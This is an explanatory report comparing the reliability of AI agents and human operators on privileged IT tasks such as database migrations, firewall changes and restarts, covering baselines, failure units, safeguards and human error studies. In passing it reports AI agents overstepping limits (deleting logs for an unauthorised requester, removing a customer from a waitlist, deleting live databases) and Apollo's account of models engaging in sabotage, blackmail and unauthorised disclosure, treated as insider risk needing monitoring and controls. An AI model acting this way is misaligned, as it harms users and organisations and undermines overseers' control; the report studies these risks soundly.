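# Comparing the reliability of AI agents and human operators on privileged tasks

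## What privileged tasks are and why agents are compared with human operators

A privileged task is work done with access that could be used to damage, expose or disable systems or data that other people depend on. Database administrators, network engineers and the on-call staff who keep online services running all do such work. As of late 2026, AI agents do some of it too. An operator is the person or agent who carries out the task. Organisations deciding how far to let agents go often require an agent to be at least as reliable and trustworthy as the person who would otherwise do the job. This test is harder to apply than it sounds, partly because "the job" includes very different kinds of action and partly because "trustworthy" combines two different things.

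### Privileged access and three examples

Most accounts on a company's computers can do little harm, but an administrator's account can delete every employee's mail and customer records. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *privileged user* in its glossary as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. The blog post *Defining privileged access* (2022) quotes Australia's cyber security centre, which likens privileged credentials to the "keys to the kingdom". The post also fairly criticises a common definition for relying on "sensitive" operations without specifying which operations those are. Defining a privileged task by the harm it could do avoids this problem, and also includes work that may not need a full administrator account, such as restarting a service that thousands of customers are using.

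A database migration changes the structure of a live database. Suppose a shop stores each customer's full name in one column and wants to store first and last names separately. The operator adds two columns, copies the data into them, switches the website over to the new columns and then deletes the old one. Adding columns to a very large table can lock it and make the checkout hang. The copying can mangle names that don't fit the expected pattern. The deletion is permanent unless there is a recent backup that can be restored.

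A firewall change alters the rules about which network connections may pass. If a new rule is too strict, customers lose the service and somebody complains within minutes. If it is too loose, a database might be open to the whole internet, but everything still works, so the mistake may go unnoticed for months until an intruder finds it. Permission changes have the same problem, since people quickly report access they lack but rarely report access they shouldn't have.

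Microsoft's published demonstration of its operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, shows how difficult the firewall case can be. A web application had lost contact with its database because the database server no longer accepted public network connections. After a person clicked to approve, the agent switched public access back on and added a firewall rule, which ended the outage. If a security team had closed public access on purpose, the same commands would have ended the outage but undone the team's work.

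Restarting a failing service can lose data or fail to fix the problem, although it looks like the most harmless of the three tasks and is often the right first step. A restart erases whatever the service held in memory, which may include half-finished payments and evidence of what went wrong. If the service was failing from overload, it restarts into the same traffic and may fail again faster. In the same demonstration, the agent traced an overloaded machine to runaway processes and killed them. This is the right fix if the processes really are runaways, but a bad one if they are doing necessary work, such as the month-end payroll run.

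### How an agent acts on these systems

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Most agents are built around a language model, which produces only text. A surrounding program sends the model an instruction, a list of the available tools and any relevant logs. The model writes a command, the program runs it on the real system and sends back the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the model outputs a completion message or a request for help, or until it reaches a limit.

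To run commands, the program needs credentials, such as a password, a secret key or a token (a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of identity). The server checks whether the credential is genuine and what it permits. This check does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the command, or on whether the command is a good idea. One of NIST's definitions of a computer user likewise covers an entity that is "human or machine".

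Some agents use the credentials of the employee who started them. Others have their own. For example, an entry in Microsoft's blog series *azure sre agent* announces a separate identity for the agent in Entra, the company's directory of accounts. The difference matters when comparing agents with people, because if an agent works under an employee's name, its failures may be logged as the employee's.

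Figures on how widely agents are used for privileged tasks come mostly from vendors and opinion surveys. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), an announcement from August, reports that the agent runs on over 3,000 of the company's internal services and has processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. Microsoft is describing its own product, and "up to 50%" is a maximum, which is less useful than an average. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey from the same month in which 27% of 140 respondents already let some low-risk agents change production systems without human review, while 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The respondents were self-selected readers and panel members of a technology news site, so the figures are only a rough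 guide to companies in general. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations reported scaling up AI agents, against 27% a year earlier, but this covers agents of every kind, most of which probably don't work with production databases.

Anthropic's study had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent, from customers of its models in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Deploying fixes to live web applications was among the riskier clusters, at 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. The classifications are a model's guesses, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000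 apparently irreversible actions, so even a low rate of mistakes among them would matter.

Official advice is more cautious than this practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Much of the work described above falls outside those limits.

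### Doing the task and staying within it

An operator can fail by doing the assigned task badly or by doing something nobody assigned. The engineer splitting the name column fails in the first way if she corrupts the names. She fails in the second way if she splits them perfectly but then deletes a table of old test accounts to save space, because she has exceeded her authority even if the accounts were worthless.

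In principle, permissions mark the limits of authority. NIST's glossary entry *privilege* describes privileges as the "authorized behavior of a subject". In practice, a credential nearly always permits more than the task does. For example, a key that can alter a table can often delete it as well. The remaining limits are set by a ticket, a policy or a shared understanding of what a sensible colleague would leave alone, and no server enforces those. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, but the employee had no authority to request that.

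GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant in an Australian gym-booking system reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. If the agent had been scored only on whether it got the booking, it would have received full marks.

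Personnel security, the field concerned with whether an organisation can trust its own staff, has a finer breakdown. Paul Martin, who once ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, adopt a standard model in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). It divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Competence and consistency bear mostly on the task, and the other two mostly on respecting its limits. Martin and Mercer think integrity, competence and consistency carry over to AI reasonably well, but "benign intentions" is less clear-cut.

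The terms for failures follow the same division. An honest error is a harmful action taken while trying to do the assigned task within the rules, such as an engineer typing the wrong server name or an agent misreading a log and restarting a healthy service. Overreach is an action beyond what the operator was authorised to do, whether or not harm follows. This definition leaves out motive because an agent's motive is much harder to establish than whether its action went beyond the assignment, which a reviewer can usually determine from the ticket and the command log.

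An insider incident is harm done through legitimate access, by negligence or by intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. It distinguishes negligence, where somebody knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents such as mistyping an email address, but counts both as insider threats. The first definition is narrower and treats an accident by a careful operator as an honest error, not an insider incident. An administrator who loses data by skipping a backup that he knows the rules require has caused an insider incident, and so has an agent that does the same despite a clear instruction. Anyone comparing an agent's record with published insider statistics first has to find out whether the statistics include accidents,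 since including them could raise the human figure a great deal.

### Why the yardstick is a person

CISA says that accidents "cannot be completely prevented", so a standard of zero failures would disqualify human operators as well as agents. The standard has to allow some failures, and the human failure rate is an obvious candidate for the limit.

Agents are also compared with human operators because an agent usually replaces a person. Martin and Mercer write that organisations adopt AI for tasks that people used to perform, and if a company rejects the agent, a task such as a migration still has to be done. The decision therefore depends on the difference between the agent's risk and the risk of whoever would do the work instead. That may be the best engineer on the team or a tired one at three in the morning. For some alerts, nobody would respond until the office opens, so the comparison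 is with a delayed response. The standard the agent has to meet depends on which alternative it is compared with.

Agents are also compared with human operators because organisations already accept the risk that human operators pose. A company that grants administrator rights knows that some holders will break things and a few may steal, so it uses safeguards such as reviews, permission limits, staged rollouts, backups and alarms. If the company requires an agent to be no worse than these people, it seems to be holding the agent to a level of risk it already tolerates, although whether that is the right standard is disputed.

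A human comparison also gives test scores a standard to be judged against. In the survey that Plumb describes, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment reported that, within the previous twelve months, at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure customers could see. Software that people write also passes its tests and then fails in front of customers, so without a comparable figure for human work it is hard to know how alarming the 61% is.

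### The proposal to treat AI models as insiders

Some security specialists take the comparison between agents and staff further, arguing that AI can also be an insider. Martin and Mercer first made this case in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access to behave in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person".

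Their longer paper sorts human insiders by how deliberate the harm is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider conceals it, when the inclination to cause harm arose and how much access the insider has. It then applies each of these criteria to AI. For example, most known human insiders turn against their organisation after they join. A deployed AI system might likewise change for the worse when it meets new data, or when well-meaning developers modify its prompts over time. The equivalent of vetting a person before hiring is testing a model before giving it access, and the developer's published description of the model serves as a rough CV. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since a person can face legal penalties but it is unclear whether an AI system could be held accountable in any meaningful sense.

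Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* makes the stronger claim that the potential insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, addressed the memorandum to the US government. It reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can do damage, whether or not the damage is intended. AI models now have the access, Apollo argues, including on classified networks, and in research settings they have engaged in sabotage, blackmail and unauthorised disclosure. Apollo concedes that behaviour in adversarial experiments does not necessarily carry over to deployment. It also argues that models may pose a higher risk than people, because most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" and the programmes built on them may not cover AI at all. It proposes adversarial testing in the setting where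 models are used, continuous monitoring, and controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded the testing and monitoring.

US guidance has not gone that far. CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI deals with its use to manipulate or deceive people. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), several security executives identify AI agents as the gap in the guide. One of them, Rex Booth of SailPoint, counts agents as insiders. SailPoint sells products for managing agents' identities, so he has a commercial interest in the wider definition.

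If agents are potential insiders, an organisation comparing them with human operators needs to know how often each misuses access, as well as how often each makes errors. Misuse by humans is hard to measure because, as Martin and Mercer point out, the most capable human insiders may never be found.

### The steps of the comparison

Comparing agents with human operators starts with defining which people are being compared, on which tasks and with which safeguards, and what counts as a failure. It then requires an estimate of how often people get a single step wrong. Organisations mostly notice whole changes rather than single steps, so the comparison also needs the rates at which changes to production fail or need reversing, for both people and agents. The worst events are too rare to show up well in these rates, so they have to be studied through incident records, including those of agents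 deleting live databases.

Records of this kind come from different tasks and different reporting habits, so the next step is to give people and agents the same tasks under controlled conditions. It then has to be settled how many trials are needed to support a claim of parity, meaning that an agent's failure rate or expected harm is no higher than that of the people measured. Equal rates can still carry unequal risks, for instance when many copies of one agent make the same mistake at about the same time, and this needs checking before anyone relies on the result. The final questions are whether parity is a sound condition for deployment, and what the comparison can establish and what it leaves open.

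## Defining a fair comparison

An agent can be more reliable than human operators under one reasonable definition of reliability and less reliable under another. The definitions differ in which people supply the baseline, what counts as a failure, which tasks are counted and which unit of exposure is the denominator. An organisation that chooses a definition after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the decision it already favoured. For tests of AI models in general, *Best Practice* (2026) recommends defining what a test measures "precisely and in advance". This guidance comes from nine countries and the European Union, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

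### Changes, years, jobs and hours

Take a company whose 40 operators make 20,000 changes to production systems a year. Of these, 1,000 fail, meaning that somebody has to fix or reverse them, and 10 of the 1,000 fail seriously. The company defines a serious failure as permanent data loss or an outage of more than an hour. An agent then takes over the work. Because it is cheap to run, it makes five times as many changes, of which 4% fail and 0.04% fail seriously. (These are round, invented figures.)

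| | 40 operators | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per year | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures per year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Serious failures per year | 10 | 40 |
| Failures per 100 changes | 5 | 4 |
| Serious failures per 10,000 changes | 5 | 4 |

The agent has a fifth fewer failures and serious failures per change than the human operators, but the company has four times as many of both per year. The agent's failure rate would have to be 1% or lower to keep the yearly totals from rising.

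Which figure matters more depends on what the extra 80,000 changes are. They may be work that the company always wanted done but couldn't staff, such as patching neglected servers. Doing that work with people would have required another 160 operators, who at the same 5% failure rate would have added 4,000 failures, so the agent is still more reliable. But the agent may instead be splitting each job into five smaller changes. A job that used to have a 5% chance of failure would then have an 18.5% chance of at least one failed change if failures are independent, although small changes are often easier to reverse. In that case the completed job is the better unit of comparison, and the agent does much worse by that measure.

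Counting failures per command would make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose people have 5 failures per 100 changes and the agent has 4, but people use ten commands per change and the agent uses fifty, most of them to read logs. People then have 5 failures per 1,000 commands and the agent has 0.8, mainly because reading logs is harmless. Counting failures per hour would make the agent look less reliable than it is. If a change takes a person an hour and the agent six minutes, the agent has eight times as many failures per hour of work.

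Person-years are a suitable unit for insider incidents, since someone who decides to steal data doesn't make that decision again with every change. But an agent has no obvious equivalent of a person-year. The company's operators each have 25 failures per year. The agent has 4,000 if it counts as one worker, or 20 per worker if it counts as the 200 people needed to make 100,000 changes.

Insurers have long had to choose units of this kind. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues borrow the insurers' criteria in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper from the driverless taxi company Waymo. These criteria require a unit of exposure to be directly proportional to the expected loss, objective, and inexpensive to verify. The number of commands is not proportional to the expected loss. The number of completed jobs is closer to proportional but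 harder to verify, since people disagree about where one job ends and the next begins. For most companies, the change is therefore probably the best main unit, with the yearly total reported next to it.

The failures and the exposure also have to come from the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper warns that the incidents include near-misses that no driver would report to the police, and that they come from several jurisdictions while the miles come only from California. A company makes the same mistake if it counts every outage but only the changes made through its deployment tool, because an engineer's hurried fix, typed directly into a server, can then add to the failures without adding to the changes.

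### Which people

The company's 5% failure rate is an average over 40 people. Suppose ten careful, experienced operators make 5,000 of the changes and fail on 2% of them, while the other thirty make 15,000 and fail on 6%. The agent's 4% is better than the average but twice the careful ten's rate. The company would therefore reduce failures by giving the agent the other thirty operators' work, but increase them by giving it the work of the careful ten, who are probably also the most expensive.

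Comparing the agent with the single best operator partly measures luck. Suppose all forty operators were equally reliable, with a true failure rate of 5%. Each would have about 25 failures a year, give or take five, and the luckiest would probably have about 15. That operator's observed failure rate of 3% would be lower than the agent's 4%, even though the agent is more reliable than any of the forty.

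*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the better attempt as the expert baseline. This is a sensible way to test whether an AI system can match strong human work, but it would be far too strict for comparing reliability. If two operators each have an independent 5% chance of failing at a change, the better-attempt baseline fails only 0.25% of the time, and no company can know in advance which attempt will be better.

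Using outside contractors as the baseline makes the standard too lenient. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, uses skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are best thought of as new hires or freelancers, because they don't know the project. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small experiment in which such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in one of METR's code repositories as its usual maintainers. An agent could therefore be faster than a contractor but still much slower than a maintainer. Besides slowing people down, a lack of context probably causes mistakes. For example, a newcomer may not know that a strange-looking firewall rule is intentional.

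When a company is deciding whether to deploy an agent, the right people to compare it with are usually those whose work it would take over. If the company is instead deciding what to require of anyone with privileged access, careful and competent staff are a better comparison.

### Which failures, and how serious

Suppose that 100 of the agent's 4,000 failures were serious, instead of 40. Its failure rate would still be 4%, against the operators' 5%, but its rate of serious failures would be one in 1,000 changes, twice the operators' rate. If an ordinary failure costs $2,000 and a serious one costs $1 million, the operators' failures cost about $600 per change and the agent's about $1,080. Anybody who compared only the overall failure rates would choose the agent, even though it does more harm.

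In driving, results can differ a good deal by crash severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had an 80% lower rate of crashes with reported injuries than human benchmarks, but only a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. The *RAVE Checklist* by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, advises caution in applying results from minor crashes to severe ones, because their causes only partly overlap. In operations, the causes of a typing error in a web page and the deletion of a database probably overlap even less.

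The company's severity scale could have three levels. Level 1 might be a failed change that the team reverses before any customer notices, level 2 a failed change that customers do notice, and level 3 a serious failure as defined above. Each level needs a test that a reviewer can apply without knowing whether a person or an agent made the change. The scale also needs a fixed period for finding failures, because some, such as an overly loose firewall rule, are discovered late. Overreach needs a separate count, because the scale grades harm and overreach may cause none.

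### The task mix

An agent can fail more often than human operators on every kind of task and still have a lower overall failure rate. Suppose the operators make 16,000 routine changes, of which 2.5% fail, and 4,000 hard ones, of which 15% fail. That gives 400 and 600 failures, or 5% of their 20,000 changes. The agent makes 95,000 routine changes, of which 3% fail, and 5,000 hard ones, of which 23% fail. That gives 2,850 and 1,150 failures, or 4% of its 100,000 changes. The agent's overall rate is lower only because hard changes are 5% of its work and 20% of the operators'.

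The remedy is to reweight one side's failure rates to the other side's mix of routine and hard changes. The agent would fail on 7% of changes if it had the operators' mix, and the operators would fail on 3.1% if they had the agent's. The operators are more reliable in both calculations, but the company has to fix the rule for sorting changes into routine and hard beforehand, or the sorting can be biased.

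The mix of changes also shifts once the agent is at work. If it hands hard changes back to people, its own record improves and theirs gets worse. Operators left with only hard changes would fail at 15% of them even if they were as careful as before, so a human baseline measured after the agent arrived would be misleadingly easy to beat.

### Bare and protected comparisons

A company's failure records contain only the mistakes that got past its safeguards. Suppose the 40 operators prepare 3,000 faulty changes a year, or 15% of all their changes, and that reviews, permission limits and staged rollouts (releases to a few servers before the rest) stop 2,000 of them. The records show the remaining 1,000, which is the 5%. The company then tests an agent in an isolated copy of its systems, without a reviewer, and finds that 10% of its changes are faulty. The agent's error rate looks twice as high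 as the staff's, but it is a third lower than the 15% they produce before safeguards.

A bare comparison measures people and agents without safeguards, here 15% against 10%, and a protected comparison measures both with safeguards. It is a mistake to compare a protected figure for people with a bare figure for agents.

The protected rate is the bare rate multiplied by the share of faults that the safeguards miss. The safeguards miss one third of the operators' faults, so the operators' protected rate is 15% × 1/3, or 5%. If the same safeguards miss two thirds of the agent's faults, its protected rate is 10% × 2/3, or 6.7%. The agent would then be more reliable than the operators without safeguards but less reliable with them. To match the operators' protected rate, the safeguards would have to stop at least half of the agent's faults.

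Safeguards may catch fewer of an agent's mistakes, because companies designed them around human mistakes and human speed. A prompt that makes the operator type a database's name before deleting it gives a hurried person a moment to think, but an agent will probably just supply the name. Reviewers know the slips their colleagues tend to make, and may be less alert to a fluent, well-explained change that rests on a false assumption. They would also have less time. The 40 operators produce about 80 changes per working day and the agent would produce 400, so reviewers who used to spend ten minutes on each change would have two. If the company watches each change for an hour after release, it would be watching about fifty at any moment in the working day instead of about ten, making it harder to tell which one set off an alarm.

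A company has to measure how large these effects are. Some safeguards should work equally well on AI agents and human operators. A permission limit, for instance, blocks a forbidden deletion no matter who issues the command.

Removing a safeguard also invalidates the evidence gathered while it was in place. Early studies of self-driving cars with a person behind the wheel had promising results, but Scanlon and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use them for claims about cars with nobody at the wheel, since the person could take over. Similarly, when an engineer approves an agent's commands, the agent's record measures the reliability of the two together. Most of the tool calls in Anthropic's study came from agents with some safeguard, so field data on agents also largely reflect performance with safeguards.

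People's own safeguards also improve. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, with modern driver assistance. These two-point differences imply that people in the newer cars had roughly a seventh fewer property claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, perhaps partly because more careful people buy newer cars. If a company is about to improve its review process, the fair human baseline is its staff using the improved process.

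### Requirements for human baselines

A company without usable records has to test people directly. Most guidance on doing so comes from AI evaluation, where a 2025 paper by K. Wei and co-authors is often cited. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on that paper in setting a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemical and biological agents. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) was an earlier response to the lack of an agreed standard for comparing people with AI.

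McCaslin and colleagues require a report to state how many people took part, their qualifications and, for full credit, how the testers recruited them. If all the experts came from one research group, the report must disclose that. It should also define "expert", because model reports have described scores as "above human average" without specifying which humans. Testers should use a statistical power calculation to choose the number of people. In the standard's invented example, 15 experts average 62% with a 95% interval from about 52% to 72%, which is too wide to settle a close comparison.

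A sample of people suited to judging general abilities can be the wrong baseline for privileged tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Few such adults could migrate a live database, so an agent that beat them would have shown very little. The paper's other requirements suit privileged tasks well: people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

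In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much conditions matter by having 153 people answer 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. In the hardest condition, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Human accuracy rose from 67% in the hardest condition to 81% in the easiest, and the number of AI models that beat the humans fell from 13 out of 20 to 6, although the models and questions were the same. Of 101 reports the researchers reviewed on benchmarks of this kind, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the rest stated a time limit for the people. Testing an on-call engineer without her usual dashboards, or with ten minutes for a job that normally takes an hour, could distort an operator comparison just as badly.

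The tools people work with now include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant and gave them a soft limit of four hours. *TasteVal* did not allow AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. If a company's engineers already work with an assistant, the realistic baseline is engineers using it. Testing them without it would answer a more academic question.

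Incentives are easy to overlook. People who earn the same however they perform may not try very hard, and people working on a copy of a database don't fear destroying the real one. McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to describe how testers motivated participants and how long a typical question took. They worry that poorly motivated participants will set the human score too low, making a model look more dangerous than it is. In a parity test, the same error instead lets an unreliable agent pass. A company that wants to err on the side of safety should therefore worry more about testing its people badly than about testing the agent badly.

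Reports also need to use the same statistics and measures of uncertainty for human and AI results, and to disclose any difference between the two tests. Some studies leave out failed attempts. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the mean of three successful builds by the agent, and METR (2026) excludes failed human attempts from its estimates of how long tasks take, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Either choice can be defensible in a study of quality or speed, but a comparison of reliability needs to include failed attempts because it measures how often people and agents fail.

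### How researchers adjusted driving benchmarks

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have already faced most of these problems. One is that the two sides report different sets of crashes. Driverless operators in the US must report any contact that causes property damage or injury, however slight, and in 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Human crash data come mainly from the police, who never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property. A similar gap arises when an agent that logs every command is compared with an engineer who corrects a slip within a minute and tells nobody.

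Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of regularly updated results, therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. If the police miss 32% of these crashes, the true rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one. With this correction, people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

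Location could reverse the result of a comparison. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet with three per million would be more dangerous than human drivers in Phoenix but much safer than those in San Francisco. Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates, limits them to passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and weights the human rates by how much its cars drive in each area. The weights have to change as the service does. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's first San Francisco routes had a lower human crash rate than the county average, but that after the commercial launch the rate for the areas it served was over 30% above average. An agent that moves from internal tools to the payment system needs a new human baseline for the same reason. Dividing by miles, or by changes, does not correct for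 these differences, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out in discussing Waymo's early comparison.

Another error came from mismatched units. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the correct benchmark is 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would wrongly look worse than human drivers if compared with 1.9. Likewise, if three faulty changes together cause one outage, a company must not count that as one failure for its staff but three for its agent.

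Even a measure that looks objective can mean different things for automated systems and people. Driverless cars get towed after fairly light impacts because a damaged sensor can keep them from driving, so counting tows would overstate the severity of their crashes. Rollbacks may pose the same problem in operations. A company that automatically reverses an agent's changes at the first alarm, but lets engineers try a quick repair of theirs first, will record more rollbacks for the agent even if the faults are the same.

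Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with the adjusted benchmarks for the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. Waymo is assessing its own product, but it publishes the crash and mileage data so others can check the figures.

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure the effect on road safety as it is. It also notes that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Noah Goodall has estimated a rate for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, by adjusting the overall rate with data from studies of everyday driving. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers are closer to the people Waymo replaces, but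 Waymo knows of no public data that cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. A company comparing AI agents with its own operators has better data, since it can look up who made each change.

When a choice remains uncertain, the RAVE checklist recommends testing how much it affects the result, or taking the option that makes the new system look less safe. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo add that developers should publish their benchmarks before the cars have driven many miles. Otherwise, an analyst with enough data can keep looking until some subset shows a significant benefit, then report only that subset. For the company with 40 operators, the equivalent would be to write and date a page or two of definitions before the agent makes its first change.

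## How often human operators make mistakes

Researchers have seldom watched operators at work and counted their mistakes. Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) write in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* that companies keep such data private for commercial and privacy reasons. The researchers therefore built an online auction site modelled on eBay and asked 21 volunteers to run it. The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 runs totalling about 66 hours, or roughly one mistake every hour and a half.

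### Experiments with volunteer operators

The auction site had two web servers that received customers' requests, five application servers that processed them, and one database. A program imitated customers by sending 200 requests per second, about a third of what the site could handle. Operators had a diagram of the system, written instructions and a live graph of how many requests the site was serving.

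Fourteen of the volunteers were graduate students, five were professional programmers and two were computing staff in the researchers' department. The researchers classed eleven as novices, five as intermediate and five as experts. They gave the novices a practice task first and did not count mistakes in it.

| Task | Runs | Average time | Examples of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | 1 h | Shutting down both web servers at once |
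| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | 2 h 20 min | Installing it on the slower of two disks |
| Upgrade a web server | 5 | 2 h | Giving the wrong location for a helper program |
| Repair a misconfigured web server after a crash | 8 | 1 h 20 min | Changing settings that were not at fault |
| Repair application servers that had hung | 4 | 1 h 30 min | Restarting the only database |
| Find a disk fault in the database machine | 4 | 1 h 40 min | Blaming the network |

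Misconfigurations accounted for 24 of the mistakes and faulty restarts for 14. In 19 cases the site immediately served fewer requests, but other mistakes did no visible harm at first. For example, three novices added an application server but left its name out of the last line of a configuration file, so it never received any work. Another novice left the database's main account without a password. Only two of the 14 people who added an application server did so without a mistake. Some operators found and fixed their own mistakes, typically after 10 to 45 minutes, while others gave up or never noticed.

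Experts also made mistakes in a large share of their runs, so experience does not reliably prevent them. The experiment can't measure how much experience helps, because only experts did the hardest tasks, upgrading a web server and looking for the disk fault. Of the four experts who looked for the disk fault, one found it in 34 minutes and the other three had not found it after about two hours. Two of those three had seen log messages reporting the fault and ignored them.

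Nagaraja and colleagues then built a safeguard called validation. The operator works on a server cut off from customers. The system sends this server copies of real requests and compares its answers with those of a server known to work. If the answers match, the server can join the live site. Validation would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes, against 17 for ordinary testing on a separate copy of the site. That would have cut the rate from about one mistake per run to one in every three runs. The figure of 28 comes mostly from replaying recorded mistakes, but validation caught a similar share in a small test with live operators, six of nine mistakes in eight new runs. It would have missed some mistakes, including unnecessary restarts, which do their harm before there is anything to check.

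The same group later built Barricade, a system that monitors an operator's commands and estimates which task is under way. It multiplies the probability of that task by the chance of a mistake in it and by the damage such a mistake would do. If the result exceeds a threshold, Barricade takes the affected servers offline and blocks risky commands until automatic tests pass. In the slides for a talk, *Barricade*, Bianchini, Oliveira and colleagues report that 20 volunteers made 82 mistakes in 64 runs, and that the system contained 75 of them.

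The published paper, *Barricade* (2010), separately reports 43 mistakes in 49 runs on an internet service. The remaining 15 runs, on a copy of a university department's email and login systems, must therefore have produced 39 mistakes, or 2.6 per run, compared with 0.9 for the internet service. The human error rate can evidently triple from one system to another, even with volunteers from the same pool.

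In an earlier and even smaller experiment in 2001, Aaron Brown and David Patterson at Berkeley had a handful of people replace failed disks in storage arrays. Even on this narrow task, some of them removed a working disk instead of the failed one, which can destroy the data.

All of these experiments are small and more than fifteen years old, and newer ones are hard to find. The volunteers edited configuration files by hand on each server, while many companies now generate these files from one central description and review every change to it. The volunteers were also new to the system, so they resemble new hires more than a company's regular staff. Both differences suggest that an experienced operator today would make fewer than one mistake per run. But today's systems are much larger and more complicated, and it is unclear how much this offsets the better tools.

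### From single steps to whole jobs

Mistakes per run are hard to compare when one run takes an hour and another takes a day, so engineers often use the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets a defined step wrong on a single attempt. If a job has *n* steps, and errors are independent with probability *p* at each step, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

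If an operator has a 0.001 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in a 50-step job is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With a 0.01 chance of error per step, it rises to about 39%.

Operators catch some of their own mistakes before any harm results. If they notice and correct a share *r* of these mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*).

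| Error chance per step | No recovery | Half recovered | 80% recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 22% | 9.5% | 4.9% |

*Chance that a 50-step job ends with at least one uncorrected mistake.*

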